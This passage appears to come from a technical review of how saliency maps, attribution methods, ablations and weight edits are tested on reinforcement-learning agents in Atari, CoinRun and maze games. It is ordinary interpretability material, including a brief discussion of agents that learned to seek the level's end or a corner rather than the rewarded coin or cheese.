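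The researchers write that all but one of those correlations are insignificant, but by their own p-values, only the correlation for the frozen score is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, with the largest accounting for less than 8% of the variance. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because the researchers counted saliency as zero after the agent died, which makes reward and saliency fall together.

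The Amidar map correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. But the map looked much the same whether these changes hurt the agent's play a little or a lot, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency hardly varied with an enemy's distance. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or farther, the correlations between distance and object saliency for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed clearly from zero. The results from the blurred-patch maps are less clear than the paper suggests. In ordinary play, these maps showed all five enemies as somewhat more salient when nearer (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32), but when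 the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five showed a detectable effect.

These experiments show that a bright region in a saliency map is not enough to conclude what the agent has learned or why. The bright regions may still have mattered to the network's output. The enemy experiment measured whether saliency changed with distance, not whether the agent dodged, so the agent may well avoid enemies. The evidence also comes from two deterministic games, one training method and one kind of network without memory. Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work badly on agents with memory, which may remember what they saw before an intervention.

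Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, also object that a person has to look at the maps, form the hypothesis and judge the outcome. When the hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or the person may have misread an accurate map. Either could account for the tunnel result, because an accurate map of an agent that had only learned about tunnels on one side of the screen would look just as lopsided. Huber and colleagues therefore favour tests that a computer can run on thousands of frames without anyone interpreting a picture.

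### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common tests check whether the pixels an explanation ranks highest affect the agent's decision most. In the deletion test, the experimenter covers the highest-ranked pixels first and records how quickly the probability of the chosen action falls. In the insertion test, the experimenter starts with every pixel covered and uncovers the highest-ranked ones first. The score is the area under the curve of this probability, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

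In the worked example, the agent jumps mainly because of a saw and slightly because of a coin, and these are the only two objects to delete. Its probability of jumping is 0.82 with both present. If an explanation ranks the saw first, deleting the saw lowers the probability to 0.38, and then deleting the coin lowers it to 0.27, for an average of 0.49 over the three points. If an explanation ranks the coin first, the probabilities are 0.82, 0.73 and 0.27, for an average of 0.61. The better ranking, saw first, therefore has the lower deletion score. It also has the higher insertion score, 0.61 compared with 0.49 for coin first, and for insertion higher is better.

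With pictures, the experimenter must also choose what to put in place of a deleted pixel, and this choice can reverse which pixel ranks as more important. Suppose a network computes 5a + 2b from two pixels with a = 0.1 and b = 1. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by 0.5 for a and 2 for b, so b ranks first. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 2.5 for a and 1 for b, so a ranks first. Both rankings are valid, because replacing a pixel with zero measures how much it contributes now, while adding noise measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in the pixel.

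Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. They showed that filling with zeros favours one group of attribution methods, while adding noise favours plain gradients. They then scored more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill. Insertion rankings were steadier because about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were still far from the training data, so the test mostly measured how quickly a method got the pictures out of that range. The fills that removed information best also made the pictures strangest, and using a model to paint in a plausible background did not solve the problem.

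Their networks classified photographs, but agents have the same difficulty. Huber and colleagues' 2021 preprint compared five methods on deep Q-networks that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 frames from each game. Two of the methods were Greydanus and colleagues' blurred patches and SARFA. The other three were occlusion, which covers square patches in a single colour; RISE, which hides many random parts of the frame at once and averages the results; and LIME, which splits the frame into regions of similar colour and fits a linear model to the effects of hiding them.

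Huber and colleagues ran only the insertion test, because deletion is too similar to how these methods make their maps. Starting from a frame of either black or random noise, they uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is how much that Q-value exceeds the overall value of the state. As a control, they also scored maps made of random numbers. The table gives the average advantage scores for Frostbite. Higher scores are better.

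| Saliency method | Starting from black | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| LIME (best version) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Blurred patches | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.16 | 0.40 |

When the insertion test starts from a black image, SARFA scores highest by a wide margin. When it starts from noise, the random map scores highest, as it did in Space Invaders, but its lead over the best real method is too small to be meaningful given how much the scores varied between frames. The difference probably arises because SARFA had covered pixels in black when it made its maps. When the researchers had it blur pixels instead, its score from noise rose to 0.73, but its score from black fell to about the level of the random map. An insertion score therefore depends partly on whether the explanation and the test hide pixels in the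 same way.

No method did well on all four versions of the test, even though Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 settings for ones that would. SARFA was best at finding what affected the choice of action, while occlusion and RISE were better at finding what affected the value of the state. This is to be expected, because SARFA's formula ignores anything that makes all actions better or worse together. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the displayed score as relevant, while maps from every other method regularly did.

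### Methods trained to pass the test

More recent methods score much higher. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisionMask, a network that takes a frame and produces one mask per action. It is trained so that the agent takes the corresponding action when given only what the mask lets through, and is left undecided when given only the rest of the frame. The paper compares VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros. and simulated driving.

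One measure is accuracy, the share of frames on which the agent takes the same action with the mask as without it. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask reached 95.9%, RISE 80.5%, and SARFA and the blurred patches 16.9% each. VisionMask also had the best insertion score (67.6%, against 38.0% for RISE), though RISE did slightly better on deletion. In the driving simulator, VisionMask's accuracy was 98.1% and SARFA's 97.6%, so the large gap between them in Super Mario Bros. does not hold in every environment.

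The accuracy comparison favours VisionMask because it is trained for almost exactly what accuracy measures. SARFA ranks the parts of a frame by their effect and was not designed to produce a mask that lets the agent keep playing. The choice of fill also affects the scores. In Super Mario Bros., Zuo and colleagues got an insertion score of 67.5% when they replaced hidden pixels with the game's background and 51.7% when they used black, but black gave the better deletion score. When they measured how stable each map was under small changes to the frame, RISE scored best by a wide margin. They attributed this to the test, which altered the frames in the same way as RISE does when it makes its maps. RISE's maps were also nearly uniform, so they gave little information about which pixels mattered.

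The most direct evidence for VisionMask's explanations comes from a handful of single frames. VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant that Mario was backing away from, and erasing the plant changed the action from moving left to jumping right. In Seaquest, erasing a highlighted shark stopped the agent from firing. Each of these small experiments tests a named object, and is easier to interpret than an area under a curve. In a survey that asked 63 people whether the maps helped them understand the agent, more than 89% of the answers were positive, but people can find a wrong explanation helpful.

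*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) works with image classifiers and optimises attributions directly for the insertion and deletion curves. This is reasonable if the goal is a good ranking. But a high score is not independent evidence for a method that was optimised for that score, so comparing it with other methods requires a different test.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test in 2018, again for image classifiers. The experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and makes a new map after each layer. If the maps still resemble the original, they mostly reflect the picture, much as an edge detector's output does.

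Most of the methods Huber and colleagues tested passed. The exception was the blurred-patch method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer turns the earlier layers' output into a choice of action. Covering the patches in black instead of blurring them made no real difference. Measuring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, fixed the problem.

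This might help because the sum of the squared output changes depends less on the particular output weights than the change for a single action does. If hiding a patch changes the last hidden layer by a vector h, the outputs change by Wh, where W holds the output weights. The sum of the squared changes is the squared length of Wh. A random W preserves relative lengths fairly well, so the patches that disturbed the hidden layer most still get the highest scores whatever the weights are. The change for a single action depends on the direction of h relative to one row of W, and random weights completely randomize that direction.

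LIME appeared to fail on one of the three measures of similarity, the one that compares edges, because that measure picked up the borders of LIME's regions. LIME takes these regions from the picture and gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the borders stay the same whatever the network does. Passing this test shows only that a map does not ignore the weights. A map can depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong object.

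### Can anyone use the explanation?

*XRL-Bench* (2024) packaged standard environments, explanation methods and scores of this kind together. The 2026 benchmarks instead test what a reader can do with an explanation. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trains three agents for the survival game Crafter, a simpler forerunner of Craftax. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads a written explanation of an agent, then predicts what that agent will do in an unseen state. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

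A language model may predict well from general knowledge of such games, so the comparison needs a reader that gets no explanation. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) include this control in the test they propose in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They propose breaking agents on purpose, for instance by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high or by cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A coding agent then tries to repair the damage, using one explanation method as often as a budget allows. The method's score is the repaired agent's performance. One control group gets no explanation method, and another gets a plain description of the fault.

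As of August 2026, this test was still a plan, with no results. Its strength is that a convincing but false explanation should get no credit. However, a low score would not show that a method's attributions were wrong, because a method could identify the right object in every frame and still be useless for finding a bug in the reward.

### Cases where the answer is known

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true attribution for a trained network. One way around this is to try the method first on a system built so that its causes are known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that "truth" here can mean either the features that determine the correct answer or the features that the model uses. In CoinRun the coin determines the reward, but if an agent has learned to run to the end of the level, a correct explanation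 of its behaviour has to refer to the end of the level.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that gradients can be computed through every step of its operation. On all 64 games they tried, its memory and screen matched those of a standard emulator exactly. They then tested how the joystick affects the screen in Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which does not change when the input changes by an infinitely small amount. When they replaced this step with a smooth approximation, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon. So far they have explained only the console, not a learned agent, but their result shows that a saliency map can be blank where the true effect is large.

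In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), Shah takes the same precaution with a method for language-model agents, which work through a task in steps such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. The method finds the step that caused a failure by changing one step and letting the agent continue from there. Before using it on real agents, Shah tested it on small artificial processes with planted causes. In one, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and a third step had no influence. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. Changing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than the total, which is the same double counting as for the agent that jumps only when a saw and an enemy are both near.

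A method for explaining a game-playing agent can be tested on a hand-written policy that jumps when it sees a saw and ignores coins, or on a network with a detector wired in by hand. If the method fails on these simple cases, there is good reason to stop pursuing it. Even if it succeeds, it may not work on a network with millions of weights.

### Checks for channels and weights

Claims about the inside of a network need further checks, because researchers can't tell just by looking whether a change to a channel was a fair one. Suppose a researcher believes that 11 of a layer's 128 channels track the cheese in a maze, sets them to zero, and finds that the agent's preferred action changes in 30% of frames. Zeroing any 11 channels does some damage, so the researcher should repeat the ablation with many random sets of 11 from the same layer. If those change the action in 28% of frames, the original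 result is little evidence that the chosen channels track the cheese.

The control channels should match the chosen channels in activation size as well as number, because some channels are almost always near zero and removing them does nothing. Control weights should likewise match in number and magnitude. The researcher should also choose the channels on one set of mazes and test them on another, since the best 11 out of 128 will look impressive on the frames used to select them, even if only by luck.

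Another common kind of evidence is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict some fact about the game, such as whether a saw is near. The observation already contains this information, so a probe that is right 95% of the time doesn't by itself show that the network has learned to detect saws. The same probe trained on the raw observation gives the necessary comparison. If it reaches 94%, the network has done almost nothing to make saws easier to detect. The comparison matters most for Craftax agents that receive a list of numbers, since a probe can detect a zombie from that list before the network has computed anything. Even a probe that clearly beats this control shows only that the information is available in the layer, and an intervention is needed to show that the policy uses it.

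The intervention should keep activations within the range they have in normal play. If a channel's values usually lie between 0 and 3, setting one to 20 may well change the action, but a change that large in any channel might do the same. Zero can be just as abnormal for a channel that is never zero in play. It is safer to resample, which means copying in activations that the network computes on another real frame. Each value is then realistic, but the combination may not be. If a researcher copies a new cheese position into 11 channels while other parts of the network still encode the old one, the later layers receive evidence of two pieces of cheese in a game that always has one. The intervention may then have a weak effect because of this conflict, even if the channels are important.

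### Whole episodes and random actions

An ablation can change single actions without affecting the outcome of the game. If it changes one action in a hundred, and the changes are independent, it will alter at least one action in 87% of 200-step episodes. Most of those changes may be harmless detours, or one may send the player into a saw. Beechey and colleagues' distinction between behaviour and outcome therefore applies inside the network too, and a study that claims a channel matters for reaching the coin should report how often the agent reaches it.

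If an agent normally finishes 80% of levels, detecting with reasonable reliability that an ablation lowers this to 75% takes about 1,100 episodes with the ablation and another 1,100 without it. Testing both conditions on the same levels can reduce the number of episodes needed.

Testing is also complicated by agents that draw their actions from probabilities, because they sometimes act differently when nothing has changed. The agent in the worked example jumps with probability 0.82, so if it faces the identical frame twice, its two actions differ 30% of the time. If the saw is missing the second time, they differ 58% of the time. An experimenter who attributed the whole 58% to the saw's removal would be including 30 percentage points that are due to chance.

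Shah uses a null intervention to measure this. It redraws the action at one step from the same probabilities, changes nothing else, and lets the agent play on many times. A real intervention has to shift the results by more than the null intervention does. Over a whole episode, redrawing an early action causes the agent to redraw all the later ones, so a harmless first step can seem important because the decisive step came after it. Shah therefore redraws each step in turn and attributes the outcome to the latest step where redrawing still clearly affects it. For example, if redrawing the jump at step 40 often saves the player and redrawing anything after step 40 never does, the player lost the episode at step 40.

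## How were objects read from a hidden layer of a CoinRun agent?

When individual pixels are scored, someone still has to decide which ones make up an object such as a saw. A hidden layer of the network may already group them that way. In 2020, researchers scored the activations of such a layer in a CoinRun agent and sorted the scores into a few groups that each followed one kind of object. They then tested two of the groups by editing the network's weights, so they examined how both objects and weights affected decisions in the same network.

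Their agent played the original version of CoinRun, which puts two small squares in the top-left corner of every frame. The shades of the squares show the player's horizontal and vertical speed, so an agent without memory can tell from one frame whether the player is rising or falling. The team trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion time steps.

The team adapted the network from a standard design. It has five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. The team thought that having five convolutional layers instead of 12 helped most, because it concentrated the object detectors in the third layer rather than across several. That layer produces 32 channels of 32 × 32 activations. Since the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for the time this takes.

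### Integrated gradients

Write a₁, a₂, … for the activations of the third layer and F for the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate. The simplest score for an activation is its size times the slope of F:

aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ

This is exact if F is a weighted sum, but it can be wrong when activations interact. Suppose F = a₁ × a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so F is 6. The slope for a₁ is 3, so its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The slope for a₂ is 2, so its score is 3 × 2 = 6. The scores add up to 12, which is twice F.

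Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for a network's inputs, corrects this by turning everything up gradually from zero. Multiply all the activations by a number α that rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, F then changes at the rate

dF(αa)/dα = Σᵢ aᵢ × ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa)

with each slope measured at the partly turned-up activations αa. Adding up these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 has to give the total change, F(a) − F(0). Each activation's share of it is

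IGᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

or the activation times its average slope along the way. In the example, the slope for a₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so a₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope for a₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so a₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 6, as it should be.

The method also works when a detector has more than enough evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so multiplying the slope by x gives x no credit. Between 0 and 2 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying that average by 2 gives 1, which credits x with the full rise.

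The CoinRun team approximated the average from slopes at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These ten points have a mean of 0.55, slightly above the midpoint of 0.5. For the product above, they would give each activation 3.3 instead of 3, so shares computed this way add up only approximately.

Even when the shares are calculated exactly, they depend on the path taken from zero. If a₁ rises to 2 while a₂ is still zero, F does not change, and a₂ gets all 6 when it rises next. The opposite order gives all 6 to a₁. Integrated gradients follows a straight line, which divides the credit equally here. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives the same result. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods can disagree, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3. The first input is always the smaller along the straight line, so integrated gradients gives it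 all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each input half. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

They also argued that only methods that follow a path from the baseline to the input satisfy a few reasonable conditions. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this claim is false if each input may only move towards its final value, as the original argument assumed. Their counterexample uses the same product and explains the change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where F is 0 at both points. A detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfies all the conditions but gives the inputs scores of 1 and −1. The claim becomes true if we add a condition that rules out negative scores when F never decreases. The straight line is one of several possible conventions, and these results don't make it wrong.

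Applying the method to a hidden layer also requires choosing whether to scale the activations or the picture. The CoinRun team scaled the activations, so halfway along the path every activation has half its normal size, a combination that possibly no frame of the game would produce. Alternatively, one can fade in the picture from black and measure how much of the change in the output passes through each hidden activation. Lundstrom and colleagues extended this second approach to start from a chosen region of a picture. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they ranked the activations in one layer by their contribution from the region around the right-hand light and removed the top 1%. The classifier's confidence went from 0.981 to 0.996, but its attribution moved to the left-hand light. When they instead ranked activations by their contribution from the whole picture, removing the top 1%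 scattered the attribution. This links an object to particular activations, although only for a single photograph.

### Sorting channels into objects

Each CoinRun frame gives 32,768 scores, most of them tiny. In one frame the team examined, ten channel-position pairs made up more than 80% of the total absolute score. To find out what such channels had in common across frames, the team used a technique that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) had applied to an image classifier.

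The technique, non-negative matrix factorization, starts from a large table with one column per channel and one row for every position in every frame. It approximates the table M as a product:

M ≈ W × H

H holds a few groups, each a list of 32 channel weights, and W shows how strongly each group appears in each row. Neither can contain negative numbers, so groups can't cancel each other out, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. Attributions can be negative, so the team put their positive and negative parts in separate rows before factorizing.

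A hypothetical layer with three channels shows the idea. The numbers are attributions to the value estimate, in percentage points.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | In terms of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near saw | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 × group A |
| Distant saw | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 × group A |
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 × group B |

Group A has weights (2, 1, 0) and group B has weights (0, 0, 1). Channels 1 and 2 always contribute in the same proportion, so one group covers both.

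*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes three things that can be factorized. Activations show what the network detected, slopes show what would change its output, and attributions show what produced the present output. The CoinRun team tried activations and attributions. Factorizing activations produced many groups for the edges of platforms, boxes and the screen. Factorizing attributions into four groups produced one each for saws, coins and enemies moving left, and one for anything moving right, whether the player or an enemy. Attributions worked better because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value estimate.

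The CoinRun team computed its groups from a few thousand frames at once, whereas the 2018 work computed new groups for every image. The team could therefore give each group a colour and follow it through a whole episode. Most groups were close to a single channel, so the factorization mainly picked out the channels that mattered most.

The team then labelled the groups by hand, based on the patches of real frames that activated each group most. A common approach is to generate a picture that activates a group as strongly as possible, but for this agent it produced featureless clouds of colour. The hand-written labels can be incomplete. The coin group also responded to the speed square in the corner when the player was running right at full speed. Another group's strongest examples all contained saws, yet it often responded to platforms with no saw on them.

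Factorization has since proved useful in much larger networks. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied a version that allows negative weights within a group to three language models, which are networks that predict text. They compared it with sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features out of many. The two methods detected concepts in text about equally well, but strengthening a factorization feature steered the model's writing towards the concept more effectively. Because Shafran and colleagues factorized activations, their features describe what a layer represents, and the steering experiments were needed to show which features affect the output.

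### Failures and false alarms

The CoinRun agent failed about 1 level in 200. The team stepped through a few of these failures with the coloured groups laid over each frame, and could usually work out what had happened. In one, a moving enemy briefly covered a saw while the player was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it steered too far to the right, and by the time the saw reappeared the agent could not avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which also made the player step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform the player was about to land on moved below the edge of the picture. Bad luck often contributed, since the agent draws its actions at random.

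The team also searched for moments when play went much better or worse than the agent had predicted. In one episode, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin group. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85%, mostly because the player, in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, had activated the saw group. A real saw was also in view. Both errors were too brief to affect how the agent played.

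The group label suggests an explanation for the second error that one could test by repainting the player in another colour. An ordinary saliency map might have shown the error as a bright patch on the player, and a viewer could easily have concluded instead that the agent was tracking its own position.

### Removing a detector from the weights

The team's strongest evidence comes from changing the network. Let v be the list of 32 weights that defines a group, and let a be the list of 32 activations that the fourth layer receives at one position. To blind the agent to the group, they subtracted the part of a that lies along v:

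a′ = a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] v

where a · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the three-channel example, v = (2, 1, 0). If a saw and a coin together give a = (4, 2, 3), then a · v = 10 and v · v = 5, so the edit subtracts 2v = (4, 2, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 3). The saw has disappeared and the coin is untouched.

The fourth layer starts by taking weighted sums of these activations, so the team could build the subtraction into its weights. They multiplied the weights once by the matrix

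P = I − vvᵀ / (v · v)

where I is the identity matrix. They had also left out the shortcuts that let information skip layers in many networks, so nothing could carry the deleted signal around the edit.

Such an edit can affect other objects. If something else activates only channel 1, giving a = (5, 0, 0), the edit turns this into (1, −2, 0), which the original layer never produces. The risk is small if the group is nearly a single channel, as it was here, because the edit then amounts to setting that channel's weights in the fourth layer to zero. Each of the layer's 32 kernels applies 25 weights to the channel, so this affects about 800 of the layer's 25,600 kernel weights.

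The team edited out the saw group in one copy of the agent and the group for left-moving enemies in another, then ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible saws. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
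| Saw group removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw group made failures on saws about 34 times as common and left the rates of other failures roughly unchanged. Removing the enemy group made failures on left-moving enemies about 29 times as common. Each edit is a control for the other, because both removed one direction from the third layer's output and neither caused the other's failures. This rules out the possibility that just any damage to that output makes the agent run into saws.

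The second edit was less precise than the first. Failures on right-moving enemies rose from 0.12% to 0.97%, or from about 12 levels to 97. Enemies can turn around, so the agent may have missed an enemy approaching from the right and collided with it after it turned. The group may also respond to some right-moving enemies. The counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

The first edit made the agent only partly blind to saws. It raised failures on saws by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.8-point increase caused by making saws invisible. The team repeated the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect saws, which a researcher who looked only at the coloured groups would have missed.

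### Objects that always appear together

Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one frame, the saw group had a negative score at one position and a positive score right beside it, even though saws are harmful to the agent. The team's best guess was that training cannot separate the effects of objects that always appear together. In CoinRun, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If their appearance together should raise the value estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could learn to add 1 point for each, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

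| In view | Network that learned 1 + 1 | Network that learned 3 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

Nothing in training distinguishes the two networks, because the last two rows never occur there. Integrated gradients would correctly assign −1 to the wall in the second network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent had learned to treat walls as dangerous.

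The scores were less reliable in unusual frames. In the frame where the player activated the saw group, most groups had large positive and negative scores at once, and much of the attribution belonged to none of the groups. The team had no good explanation but suggested that rare frames have little influence on the factorization because it gives every frame equal weight. The account of that false alarm therefore depends on some of the least reliable scores. The team also picked its failure cases by hand, so they show that the method can explain a failure but not how often it does.

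In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the coin from the end of the level in experiments on their own CoinRun agents. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the value estimate was much higher near the end, but the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. They then let the player pass through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stayed there, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The policy had learned to move right and the value function to favour the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

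The 2020 attributions explain the agent's value estimate, not its policy. For saws and left-moving enemies, the weight edits also showed an effect on the policy, since removing those groups changed how the agent played. The team made no such edit for coins. When members of the group around Langosco ran the 2020 agent on levels with the coin moved, it ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. Removing the coin group might therefore have changed the value estimate far more than the agent's behaviour.

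They also repeated the attribution on levels with moved coins, and the coin generally no longer received a positive score. This result is harder to interpret because the new levels came from a later version of CoinRun without the speed squares, so the pictures differed from those the agent was trained on in more than the coin's position. They also recomputed the groups on the new levels, so a weaker coin group could have dropped out of the list even if it still contributed a little.

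### Five agents compared

Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied two other attribution methods to five kinds of CoinRun agent: a deep Q-network, a plain PPO agent, and three curiosity-driven agents. The curiosity-driven agents earned extra reward for reaching situations that a separate network predicted badly.

The first method, Grad-CAM, weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average slope, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part as a single map. The second, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the activations one layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to relevance propagation because it can give different scores to two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. Grad-CAM's drawback for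 finding objects is that adding the channels together discards the information the 2020 team used to tell saws from coins.

Pandev reports that one curiosity-driven agent gradually focused on platform edges and collectible items, while the deep Q-network's maps remained broad and often missed anything useful. The measurements do not clearly support this, because that curiosity-driven agent's maps covered the most of the picture (37.6%) and the deep Q-network's covered the least (28.1%). Elsewhere, the paper describes the deep Q-network's attention as narrow.

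Pandev also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, on frames from each agent's play. Its reconstructions of the deep Q-network's frames were blurrier, which Pandev took as a sign of poor internal representations. But the autoencoder received only the frames, not the agents' activations, so the blur could equally reflect which parts of the game each agent visited.

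The agents were also poor subjects for this purpose. Each trained on only ten levels for 1 million steps, while the 2020 agent trained for 2,000 times as many. The 2020 team had found that readable groups largely disappeared when an agent learned from only 100 levels. Pandev's comparison adds little about how a CoinRun agent uses objects, because it never removes an object or changes a channel to see whether the agent's action changes. A simple test, such as painting out the nearest saw in the same thousand frames for all five agents, would have been more useful.

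## Do particular channels stand for particular objects?

In the 2020 CoinRun agent, the groups for saws, coins and enemies were each close to a single channel. If this were true of game-playing agents in general, we could trace a decision to an object fairly easily by finding the object's channel, changing it and seeing whether the action changes. Two studies of maze-navigating agents had different results. Mini and colleagues found channels in a Maze agent that follow the cheese, and used them to redirect the agent. A master's project at the University of Cape Town then looked for similar channels in an agent trained on Heist, which has four kinds of target, and concluded that the agent uses the same channels for all four.

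A channel that stands for blue keys should be active at blue keys and not at other things, and changing it should affect what the agent does about blue keys and little else. A channel can meet the first condition without meeting the second, because later layers may not use its output.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the Maze agent on 100,000 mazes, always with the cheese in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes walks to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues studied its choice at the "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. In 5,239 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

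A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The agent was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was many steps away, and also when it was far away in a straight line, although only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. The cheese's influence on the agent's decision therefore depends on where the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues looked for where the network represents the cheese by plotting the activations of the 128 channels halfway through the network, using the same maze with the cheese in different places. In channel 55, a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese. They picked out 11 such channels by eye.

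They then tested the 11 channels by resampling, which replaces the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the agent act as if its own cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was in a different place. When the activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually still went to the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese that is far away.

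The channels probably carry some information about the rest of the maze too, since 11% is not zero. A second experiment gives a better idea of how much, because it includes a control with 11 other random channels. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in the action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
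|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Changing the cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, so the link to the cheese is specific to them. But resampling these channels with the cheese in the same place still had 70% as much effect as resampling them with the cheese in a random place. The percentages are probably small because most squares lie in corridors, where only one direction makes sense. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than their hypothesis predicts. They also point out that they chose the channels by eye, so they may have favoured ones that have a large effect on the action anyway.

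### Writing in a false cheese

Mini and colleagues next set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that layer unchanged. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work everywhere, and it worked less well at locations farther from the path to the top-right corner.

They measured success with the normalised path probability,

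(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

where π₁ to πₙ are the probabilities that the agent gives to the n correct moves on the shortest path to the target. This is a kind of average probability per move, so it doesn't automatically fall for longer paths. They took the real cheese out of the maze, targeted each square in turn and averaged the results. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the edit to channel 55 gave 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695.

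The gap between these numbers compounds over many moves. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path without deviating 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. It may well reach the target much more often than that, because it can also correct a wrong move.

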